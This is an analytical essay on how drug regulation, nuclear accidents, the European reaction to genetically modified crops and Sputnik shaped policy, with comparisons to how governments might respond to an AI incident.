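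Large companies had little reason to seek repeal. Time's *Medicine* (1962) reported that the new law would make little difference to the leading drug companies, whose standards were already high, while weaker competitors would have to spend money to catch up and some might close. Congress also kept adding to the 1938 law, with rules for prescriptions in 1951, food additives in 1958 and colourings in 1960, so repealing it would have disrupted much more than the approval of new medicines.

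### The drugs that never arrived

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law in 1973. Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active compound that nobody had marketed before. American companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the earlier years and projected it forward. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, which implies that the law prevented about 25 a year. If some of those drugs would have saved lives, some patients died because of the law.

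One reply is that the law didn't cause the whole decline. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law took effect, and it also fell in other countries. A model fitted to the boom of the 1950s wouldn't account for other reasons the boom might have ended, such as chemists having already found the drugs that were easiest to find. The effectiveness requirement was also less new than it looked. The FDA's commissioner testified in 1964 that the agency had long weighed the benefits of drugs for grave diseases, because many of those drugs were too dangerous to allow unless their benefits justified the risk.

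Defenders of the law can also object that counting new drugs gives a cure and a useless pill equal weight, when the law was meant to stop useless pills. Peltzman answered that companies whose drugs didn't work already suffered in the market, which would leave the regulator little to add. This is hard to reconcile with the long trade in worthless remedies before 1938. But doctors prescribed most of the drugs Peltzman counted, and they were harder to fool than the buyers of patent medicines.

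The law probably delayed or prevented some useful drugs, though fewer than Peltzman's figure suggests. Whether the protection justified that loss depends partly on how people weigh a death from a bad drug against a death for lack of a good one. A 1977 essay from the Cato Institute makes this point and describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy experts gave to attempts to measure over-regulation. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, which suggests that the normal process can do great harm in an emergency.

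Harm from an unsafe drug is also easier to recognize than harm from a delayed one. The parents of a child harmed by thalidomide knew what had caused the injury and could tell a reporter, whereas a patient who dies because a drug is five years late usually has no idea that the drug could have existed. Too little regulation can therefore produce another focusing event, while too much seldom does, and this helped the 1962 law survive even well-argued criticism.

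## Nuclear policy after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Both drug laws came from the United States, so they can't show how much the outcome of a shock depends on the country. Nuclear power offers a better comparison, because the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) each alarmed many countries at once, and their governments responded very differently.

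### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a water pump stopped at one of Three Mile Island's two reactors. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The control panel did not show the operators that the valve was open, and they turned off pumps needed to cool the core. About half of the core melted, though the steel vessel around it held. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) recounts that the same valve problem had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers had asked for a warning to go to all similar plants, but the request got lost in the bureaucracy.

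The Three Mile Island accident did almost no measurable harm to health. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, concluded that the main health effect was mental distress, which was short-lived for the general public.

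The public reacted strongly to Three Mile Island, even though the radiation dose people received was small. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. Officials gave confused advice about evacuation, and roughly 140,000 people left the area. In polls by CBS News and the *New York Times*, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979. Approval was down to 34% after Chernobyl, recovered to 57% by 2008, and fell to 43% after Fukushima.

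After six months, the Kemeny Commission's *Overall Conclusion* called for "fundamental changes" in the NRC and the industry. Six of the commission's twelve members voted to ask for a ban on new plants until the reforms were in place. According to Time's *Energy*, the proposal failed only because Kemeny, who had supported other versions of a ban, abstained.

The NRC had already stopped issuing licences, but only briefly. It allowed low-power testing again in February 1980, licensed a reactor for full power that August, and licensed more than 40 others over the next nine years. The lasting changes were in how companies ran their plants. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists sweeping reforms of operator training, emergency planning and oversight.

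The industry also created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, regularly visit every American nuclear plant and grade it. The chief executives of rival companies see the grades, though the public doesn't, and the industry's insurer charges more for badly run plants. INPO also circulates reports of equipment failures. Such reports might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. The companies accepted this oversight because another accident at any plant would have hurt them all.

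Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The company replaced its leaders only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

INPO and the stricter rules easily pass the five-year durability test, though the regulator has come under political attack. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a Republican Congress targeting nuclear safety enforcement in the 1990s. Lovering reports in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner without cause in 2025, which raised doubts about the agency's independence.

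### Did the accident end American nuclear construction?

American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although the accident is commonly blamed for the halt. The last order before the long gap came in 1978. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) calculates that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

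Utilities had ordered too many plants. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% a year later in the decade. Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, which made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for years. Koomey adds that costs also rose and projects ran late in France, Germany and Britain, though none of them had a comparable accident.

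Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. But they start from a goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, and by 1979 utilities were already cancelling many plants.

The Three Mile Island accident did more damage to plants under construction than to those already running. New safety rules led to redesigns and delays. One NRC rule required detailed emergency plans for the area around each plant, which gave local opponents a powerful way to obstruct new plants. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that residents could not safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant on Long Island, and refused to take part in planning. The owner finished the plant at a cost of about $6 billion but never ran it commercially.

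Three Mile Island therefore probably deepened and prolonged a slump in reactor orders that had other causes. If the same accident had happened in 1968, when utilities were eager to build, it might have led to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and better training without stopping new orders. The accident is thus a poor precedent for a scenario in which one incident stops an AI industry whose customers want more of its products.

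### Sweden's vote to leave nuclear power

Sweden made the most drastic decision after Three Mile Island. The opposition Social Democrats, who supported nuclear power, had resisted calls for a referendum. A week after the accident, their leader, Olof Palme, agreed to one, which helped keep the issue out of that year's general election. Csereklyei reports that the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt concluded that Sweden wouldn't have held the referendum without the accident, and that short-term party interests were a major reason for holding it.

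In March 1980 Swedish voters chose among three options, all of which promised to give up nuclear power eventually. Two of them, which together won 58% of the vote, let Sweden finish the reactors it was building and use them before the phase-out. The third, which would have closed all reactors within ten years, won 39%. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out.

Sweden had six working reactors at the time of the vote and twelve by 1985. Chernobyl dropped heavy fallout on the country, and in 1988 parliament decided to close two reactors early, but abandoned that plan three years later. In 1997 it gave up the 2010 deadline as well. Two reactors closed for political reasons in 1999 and 2005, and four more between 2015 and 2020 because they were losing money. In 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors, and in 2025 it approved state loans for new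 ones.

Sweden's promise to close its nuclear reactors officially stood for 17 years but imposed few burdens on anyone in that time. Because the deadline was distant, politicians could satisfy an alarmed public and leave the closures to their successors.

### Chernobyl in Italy and France

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 during a badly planned safety test. The explosion spread radioactive material over much of Europe, and the authorities eventually relocated more than 300,000 people. The Soviet government waited 36 hours to tell local residents, and other countries found out after monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, writes that the public came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption, secrecy and decisions made by too few people.

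In November 1987, Italy held a referendum that included three questions on nuclear power. They covered the government's power to override local councils that refused a plant, payments to councils that accepted one, and the state electricity company's part in foreign projects. Between 72% and 81% voted against nuclear power on each question. Although none of the questions was about closing Italy's plants, politicians treated the result as a general verdict against nuclear power, and the last plants had closed by 1990.

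Italy gave up nuclear power fairly easily because its plants supplied less than 5% of its electricity. Campaigners were also well organized, and the Greens had entered parliament in June 1987. When Silvio Berlusconi's government later tried to bring nuclear power back, opponents collected signatures for another referendum. The Constitutional Court had approved the referendum before the Fukushima accident. In June 2011, 94% of voters rejected the government's plan. Italy still has no working reactors, but in 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government sent parliament a bill to permit them.

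France continued with nuclear power after Chernobyl. It had little coal, oil or gas of its own, and the state had built reactors quickly after the 1973 oil crisis. By the mid-1980s they supplied 65–70% of the country's electricity, and a government that wanted to abandon them would have had almost nothing to replace them with. The large parties, including the Communists, supported the programme, and French officials played down the fallout from the accident.

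Governments agreed on two treaties much more quickly than on energy policy. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, they adopted one convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and another on helping the countries affected. Both are still in force 40 years later. As with the American drug laws, much of the preparation had been done beforehand. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The treaties also required little of governments, since a country could sign both and keep building reactors.

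### Fukushima in Germany and Japan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high destroyed its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down.

Three days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended Germany's eight oldest reactors. She also asked two commissions for advice. The reactor safety commission found that German plants were at least as safe as Fukushima Daiichi and that the same accident was virtually impossible there. An ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. On 30 May the government announced that the eight reactors would stay closed and the others would follow by 2022. The lower house of parliament approved the plan on 30 June with 513 of 600 votes.

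Fukushima changed Merkel's policy more than it changed German opinion. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) cites polls in which support for a complete phase-out was already 62% in August 2010 and rose to 71% just after the accident. Social Democrats and Greens had agreed on a phase-out when they governed in 2000, and Merkel's coalition had postponed it only months before Fukushima. The Greens stood to gain from any hesitation. On 27 March 2011 they won enough votes to lead the state of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for almost 58 years.

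Goebel and colleagues also measured how the accident and the government's decision affected public concern. They used a survey that interviews about 20,000 Germans every year, and about half of the 2011 interviews happened to take place before the accident. They compared people's answers with their 2010 answers to separate the accident's effect from lasting differences between people. The share who were "very concerned" about protecting the environment rose by 6–7 percentage points after the accident and fell by 8–9 points after the phase-out announcement.

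The researchers conclude that Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power helped to calm people. The response to Chernobyl provides some support. Concern in West Germany rose by 10–12 points in 1986, no phase-out followed, and concern was still 4–10 points higher in the next three years. But after Fukushima, concern began to fall about six weeks after the accident, before the government had announced the phase-out and while news coverage was declining. In Switzerland, concern stayed high through 2011, although the government also announced a phase-out that May. It didn't close any reactors straight away, which may explain the difference. If the researchers are right, a fast and visible measure can reduce the public pressure that might have led to more.

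Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, a few months later than planned because Russia had cut off gas supplies. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz, from Merkel's party, called the exit a serious strategic mistake. By then crews had demolished the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, once one of the country's largest nuclear plants. Reversing the decision would have meant rebuilding much of the industry.

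Japan stopped using nuclear power sooner than Germany, without passing a law to do so. Its 54 reactors had supplied almost 30% of its electricity. Each had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and by custom its owner needed local leaders' agreement to restart it. After the Fukushima accident, local leaders mostly refused, and the last operating reactor went offline in May 2012. Two ran again from that summer until September 2013.

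In September 2012 Japan's government proposed ending nuclear power by the 2030s, but three months later it lost an election to the Liberal Democrats, who dropped the idea. They kept a new, more independent regulator, whose stricter standards took effect in 2013. The first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. By February 2023 a slim majority in an *Asahi Shimbun* poll supported restarts, and in January 2026 Fukushima Daiichi's owner restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident, bringing the number of restarted reactors to 15. Owners have permanently retired 21 of the original 54.

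In 2012, Japan's shutdown was more complete than Germany's, but it depended on many local refusals, which later governors could withdraw one at a time. The German government set a timetable for its shutdown in law and dismantled the plants.

### Measuring the effect across countries

Csereklyei compared how much reactor capacity 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009. The statistical model accounted for energy use and for the previous year's construction, since countries that are already building reactors tend to continue. Three Mile Island had no measurable worldwide effect, but new construction declined strongly in the United States afterwards. Chernobyl had a large worldwide effect, which wore off in China by 1995, India by 1999 and South Korea by 2005, but lasted until the end of the data in Germany, Belgium and Canada.

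The size of the Chernobyl effect is less certain than it looks. Csereklyei takes the estimate of −0.82 to mean that countries would have started 82% more capacity without the accident. The model uses logarithms, so the estimate implies a fall of 1 − e^(−0.82), or about 56%. Allowing for a general downward trend reduces the fall to about 42%. Both figures may still be too high, because Csereklyei tried more than 30,000 combinations of effect lengths for each country and kept the one that fitted best, which tends to overstate effects.

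The model also can't separate the effect of an accident from the effects of anything else that changed in the same years. Its estimate for Three Mile Island in the United States covers every year from 1979 to 2009, including years of high interest rates and surplus capacity. The model even gives a large estimate for Chernobyl's effect in France, where Csereklyei thinks the real reason may be that the country already had enough reactors.

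*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) studied 34 countries and found that the slowdown after Chernobyl was concentrated in democracies. In the 15 democracies, annual growth in the number of working reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 per country, compared with 0.3 or less in the other countries. But the number of working reactors reflects orders placed years earlier. American utilities had stopped ordering by 1979, so the American fleet was bound to stop growing around 1990 regardless of Chernobyl. Another explanation for the global slowdown, from a study described by the Swedish research institute IIIEE, is that by the 1990s few large, rich countries with fast-growing demand were left to adopt nuclear power.

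Makarin and colleagues' more original finding is that politicians backed by the nuclear industry's rivals became more likely to oppose nuclear power after Chernobyl. The accident gave these rivals a respectable argument for what they already wanted. The researchers matched donations from fossil-fuel companies to votes in the US Congress. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no more likely to vote against nuclear power. Afterwards they were, especially on close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to raise other safety issues.

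### Movements, parties and alternatives

Public opposition can stop nuclear projects without an accident. Austrian voters narrowly refused to open a finished nuclear plant in November 1978, before any of the three accidents, and protests in the 1970s stopped a planned plant at Carnsore Point in Ireland. Where an accident did lead a country to close reactors, it usually strengthened an existing movement.

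| Country and accident | Politics beforehand | Alternatives | First response | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Three Mile Island | Strong local protest groups | Coal and surplus capacity | Licensing pause, stricter rules, INPO | Rules and INPO remain; two new reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 |
| Sweden, Three Mile Island | Parties divided | Hydropower, but not enough | Phase-out by 2010 | Six reactors; state loans for more |
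| Italy, Chernobyl | Organized campaigners, new Green party | Oil, gas and imported electricity | Referendum and closures | No reactors; government wants to permit them |
| France, Chernobyl | Large parties in favour | Very few | No change of course | About two-thirds of electricity is nuclear |
| Germany, Fukushima | Majority for a phase-out, strong Green party | Coal, gas and growing renewables | Eight reactors closed, phase-out by 2022 | No reactors |
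| Japan, Fukushima | Governing parties in favour, local leaders with an informal veto | Expensive imported fuel | All reactors offline | 15 reactors restarted under stricter rules |

Party competition explains more of this variation than the danger itself, which explains little. Germany had hardly any risk of a tsunami, while Japan had just suffered one. Merkel and Palme both led parties that supported nuclear power, and both changed course when an election made the old position politically damaging. French leaders faced no comparable rival.

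The alternatives to nuclear power mattered too, because a country that got 5% of its electricity from reactors could give them up far more easily than one that got 70%. A scenario in which every government responds to an AI incident in the same way needs a reason why these differences no longer matter. It also needs a date for the incident, because a government that could easily switch off AI in 2026 might find it as hard by 2030 as France would have found closing its reactors.

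## The European reaction against genetically modified crops

The three nuclear accidents did very different amounts of harm, but in each case the public was reacting to a real accident. Europe turned against genetically modified (GM) crops, which have had their DNA altered in a laboratory, without any such accident. Nobody has traced an outbreak of illness to an approved GM crop. Yet European supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products within about two years, and the laws that followed are still in force.

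### A pause before any accident

Genetic engineering had begun with an unusual act of restraint. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Robert Pollack, who ran the course, feared the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. He urged Berg to stop the experiment, and Mertz gave it up.

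Three years later, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The group conceded that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause.

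In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide what should happen next. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that most of the work resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. These ranged from laboratory coats and no eating at the bench for the safest experiments to air locks and exit showers for the most dangerous that could go ahead. Scientists were to keep putting off a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The organizers expected to relax the precautions if the risks proved smaller than they feared, and this is what happened. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, and it began loosening them within three years. Biologists have since done millions of such experiments without any documented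 harm to public health.

Asilomar shows that people can hold back a technology before it hurts anyone, but the conditions were very favourable. The pause lasted seven months and affected a small number of laboratories whose leaders mostly knew each other. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet, though Stanford applied for a patent on it during the pause. A few years later, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

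Some critics whom Yi cites complain that the conference considered only technical risk and left out how the technology might affect society and who would control it. When GM food reached Europe twenty years later, many of the objections were about its social effects and who controlled it.

### Mad cows and modified soya

Through the late 1980s and early 1990s, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe despite bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of a fatal human brain disease, and that the most likely cause was BSE. The human disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

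BSE left people with little trust in official assurances about food just before regulators had to give some about GM crops, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification and few people thought it did. Two weeks after the British announcement, the EU approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. The first shipments arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya, and Greenpeace activists tried to stop them at the ports. Because manufacturers put soya in more than half of all processed foods, shoppers couldn't easily avoid it.

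Some Europeans had accepted GM food before this. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling a paste made from GM tomatoes. The paste was clearly labelled, cost less than the ordinary kind, and sold well for more than two years.

Governments on the continent resisted before the British public did. In January 1997 the European Commission approved a maize that makes its own insecticide, although most member governments objected. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks. More than 1.2 million of Austria's roughly eight million people then signed a petition against GM food and crops.

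In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. He had modified the potatoes to make an insecticidal protein from snowdrops, and no company planned to sell them. The institute suspended him within days and ended his career there, which made it look like a cover-up. The affair became a national scandal in February 1999, when about twenty scientists publicly took Pusztai's side and newspapers began campaigning against "Frankenstein food". Prime Minister Tony Blair said he was happy to eat GM food himself, an attempt at reassurance similar to Gummer's with the beefburger. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the experiments that June and found them too badly designed to support any conclusion.

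By then shops had already decided to drop GM ingredients. The frozen-food chain Iceland had announced in March 1998, five months before Pusztai's broadcast, that it would remove them from its own products. Other chains followed in early 1999, and in a single week that April, Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé did the same. Shops also stopped selling the tomato paste.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. The EU approved no new GM crop from October 1998 to May 2004. No law established this halt, and the EU later denied before the World Trade Organization (WTO) that there had been one.

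The EU adopted the rules in two regulations in 2003. Food needs a label if more than 0.9% of any ingredient comes from an approved GM crop, even if the ingredient is a refined oil in which no laboratory could detect modified DNA. Companies also have to record where GM material came from and who bought it. But meat, milk and eggs need no label, even if the animals ate GM feed. European farmers continued to import huge quantities of soya for their animals, most of it GM, and the public mostly did not object.

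Austria's ban, Iceland's decision and the last EU approval all came before the Pusztai scandal of February 1999, so the dates don't support the common view that the scandal turned Europe against GM food. It probably made the British supermarkets move faster, though they might well have moved anyway.

### Why the United States did not follow

The United States had an incident that looks more like a warning shot than anything that happened in Europe. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved a maize called StarLink for animal feed only, because it couldn't rule out that a protein in the maize would cause allergies. In September 2000 a laboratory working for campaigners found StarLink in taco shells from a grocery shop. The manufacturer recalled the shells, and recalls eventually covered about 300 products. Aventis, the company behind StarLink, gave up its licence and later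 helped pay farmers $110 million in compensation.

A well-known product contained StarLink, a GM maize that nobody had approved for people to eat and that the EPA had worried about, so the public knew what to blame. But when health officials tested blood from people who had reported allergic reactions, they found no sign that StarLink was responsible. The EPA fixed the specific problem by no longer approving GM crops for feed alone. The GM share of American maize land rose from about 25% in 2000 to 86% in 2010.

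Trust in regulators is the usual explanation for the difference. *Worlds Apart?* (1999), by George Gaskell and colleagues, compared survey results and found that Americans had more confidence than Europeans did in the agencies responsible for their food. The FDA still had the reputation it earned by keeping thalidomide off the American market. British officials had lost credibility over BSE, which the agriculture minister John Gummer had played down in 1990 by offering his daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

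Trust explains the differences within Europe less well. Austria found no BSE in its own cattle until 2001, yet it was one of the first countries to ban GM maize. Spain started growing GM maize in 1998 and kept growing it after finding BSE in 2000. Distrust probably made people more receptive to the campaign against GM food, but something else determined where it won.

**Organized opposition** already existed in Europe when the soya arrived. Campaigners there had worked on genetic engineering since the 1980s and had members, arguments and press contacts. Green parties sat in many parliaments, and by 1999 they were in government in France and Germany. EU procedure also helped the campaigners, because a minority of governments could hold up an approval. American campaigners discovered StarLink, but they had no comparable party. The FDA had also decided in 1992 that GM foods generally needed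 neither special approval nor a label, so American shoppers who wanted to avoid GM food often couldn't tell which products contained it.

Opponents of GM crops could apply pressure through retailers. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many under their own brands, so campaigners had to persuade only a handful of companies. Each chain could replace GM ingredients fairly cheaply and feared losing customers to a rival that did so first. Pressure on buyers also worked in the United States on the rare occasions when one buyer was large enough. Monsanto stopped selling a GM potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other big buyers turned away from it, even though American regulators had approved it and most of the public didn't care. Local opponents of AI data centres can apply similar pressure today through the planning permission process.

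The supermarkets' choice was easier because Roundup-resistant soya gave European shoppers nothing they could notice. It saved farmers work and earned money for Monsanto, so shoppers would have borne any risk for somebody else's benefit. Europeans never mounted similar resistance to insulin from GM bacteria, which diabetics plainly need. The tomato paste is a partial exception, since shops dropped it even though it was cheaper, but shoppers could easily give up a saving of a few pence.

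Retailers' decisions and the lack of any benefit to shoppers together explain the speed of the reaction better than trust does. A supermarket can drop GM ingredients without proof of harm, a majority in parliament or even many worried customers, so long as it loses nothing by switching. An AI scenario can't simply copy this pattern, because hundreds of millions of people use AI products and would notice if a company withdrew them. The better comparison is with AI that a bank or hospital uses on people who never asked for it.

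### Safety and the other objections

The main scientific reviews have found GM crops about as safe to eat as other crops. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years, and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). They also compared long-term disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little, and found no pattern of harm from GM food. The comparison is crude, because diets and health care differ in many other ways, but a large effect should have shown up.

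The environmental evidence was more mixed. In British field trials reported in 2003, fields of GM beet and oilseed rape contained fewer weeds, butterflies and bees than conventional fields, while GM maize fields contained more. The differences came from the weedkiller that farmers could use on the modified plants, rather than from the modification itself. The National Academies also found that heavy reliance on one weedkiller had led to resistant weeds that had become a serious problem for American farmers.

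Many critics had objections that didn't depend on whether the food was safe. They didn't want a few companies to own patents on seeds, or organic farmers to lose their certification because of pollen from GM fields. They also thought people should be able to refuse a food for any reason. Reassurance about safety therefore changed few minds, and officials who treated the whole dispute as a misunderstanding of the science left these objections unaddressed.

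The resulting rules may have concentrated ownership further. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, report that the studies needed for EU approval often bring the cost of developing a GM crop to tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford. Monsanto could pay for these studies, but a small European company with a useful disease-resistant potato had little chance of selling it.

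### What remains of the restrictions

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt in approvals had caused undue delay and that six countries had banned approved crops without proper risk assessments. The panel didn't decide whether GM food was safe, and it left the EU's approval and labelling laws standing. The halt had already ended, so Europe had little to change. The EU later approved dozens of GM crops for import, which satisfied much of the exporters' commercial interest.

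Growing GM crops in Europe remained almost impossible. A 2015 law let each member state ban cultivation without showing that the crops were dangerous, and 17 countries and four regions used it. EU farmers can grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. In 2023 they planted it on about 48,000 hectares, roughly 0.05% of the EU's arable land, and nearly all of that was in Spain. The area planted in Spain had fallen by two-thirds in ten years.

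The restrictions have lasted well over five years, the threshold for durability. This is partly because they caused Europeans little hardship. Farmers could import GM feed, and shoppers had plenty of other food. Giving up GM crops was about as easy for Europe as giving up its few nuclear plants was for Italy.

The first major loosening applies to newer methods, which the EU calls new genomic techniques (NGTs). The best known is CRISPR, which can make a small change at a chosen point in a plant's DNA, often without adding DNA from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing GM law covered plants made with such techniques. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. In the Council of the EU, where member governments vote, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had opposed them, and Belgium,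 Bulgaria and Germany had abstained.

The new regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once national authorities confirm this, the plants are exempt from GM law, and food made from them needs no GM label. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) confirms that these plants will stay under the existing GM rules.

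Parliament also insisted that plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides stay out of Category 1, however small the edit, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Europeans objected to these two traits in the soya and maize of the 1990s. For weedkillers, at least, the exception restricts breeders less than it would have then, since Regnault-Roger and colleagues count only 59 studies of weedkiller tolerance among more than 1,000 on edited crops.

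The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GM rules. The Commission must still decide what information companies have to submit to prove that a plant belongs in Category 1.

Opponents have meanwhile gone to court. On 2 September Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a legal challenge, and TASR's *PM Fico* quotes him as saying that there is no evidence for the assurance that "everything is fine". *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, published by the anti-GM campaign website GMWatch, reports that the EU's courts had registered that case and another from German organic breeders by 23 September. SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports Slovakia, argues that edited plants are GM organisms under the 2018 ruling and that shoppers are losing their right to know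 what they buy. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because the court was interpreting a law that legislators have since changed. The second repeats the complaint that campaigners made about soya in 1996.

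## Sputnik, DeepSeek and shocks that speed development up

People alarmed by poisonous medicines, reactor accidents and GM food wanted less of those technologies. A shock can also make a country develop a technology faster, usually because a rival seems to have got ahead. Scenarios that assume restraint often leave this out, though Sputnik, the best-known technology shock of the Cold War, had this effect.

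### What Washington knew before October 1957

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The 184-pound metal sphere only transmitted radio beeps. Americans worried more about the rocket, because one that could lift a satellite could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

The launch did not surprise the American government. The White House had announced an American satellite programme in *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955), and Soviet scientists announced theirs within days. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, intelligence analysts estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could launch a satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 analysts brought the date forward to the end of 1957. By June the CIA was reporting that a launch was imminent.

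The United States could have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union did. In September 1956, an army rocket designed by Wernher von Braun's team flew high enough to release one, but it carried sand in its nose cone instead. President Eisenhower's administration had assigned the satellite to a separate navy project, Vanguard, so that scientists could share its data freely and the work wouldn't delay military missiles.

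### A calm president and an alarmed capital

Eisenhower at first called Sputnik a matter of scientific interest. Five days after the launch, in *The President's News Conference* (1957), he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota" and that nobody had ever considered the American programme a race.

Eisenhower had good reason to be calm. U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the pictures showed no preparations to deploy long-range missiles. But the flights were secret and violated Soviet airspace. *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024) recounts that Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, advised him to tell the public about them and Eisenhower refused. So he was asking people to trust him without showing them the evidence.

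His opponents offered a more complete story. Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to be president, called Sputnik proof of growing communist superiority in missiles, blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts and demanded an investigation. According to NASA, the furore took several days to build while commentators worked out what the launch meant for national security. On 21 October the trade magazine *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* describes the anger this caused among people who had assumed the Soviets were far behind and learned that their government had known otherwise. In mid-November *Life* published "The Case for Being Panicky".

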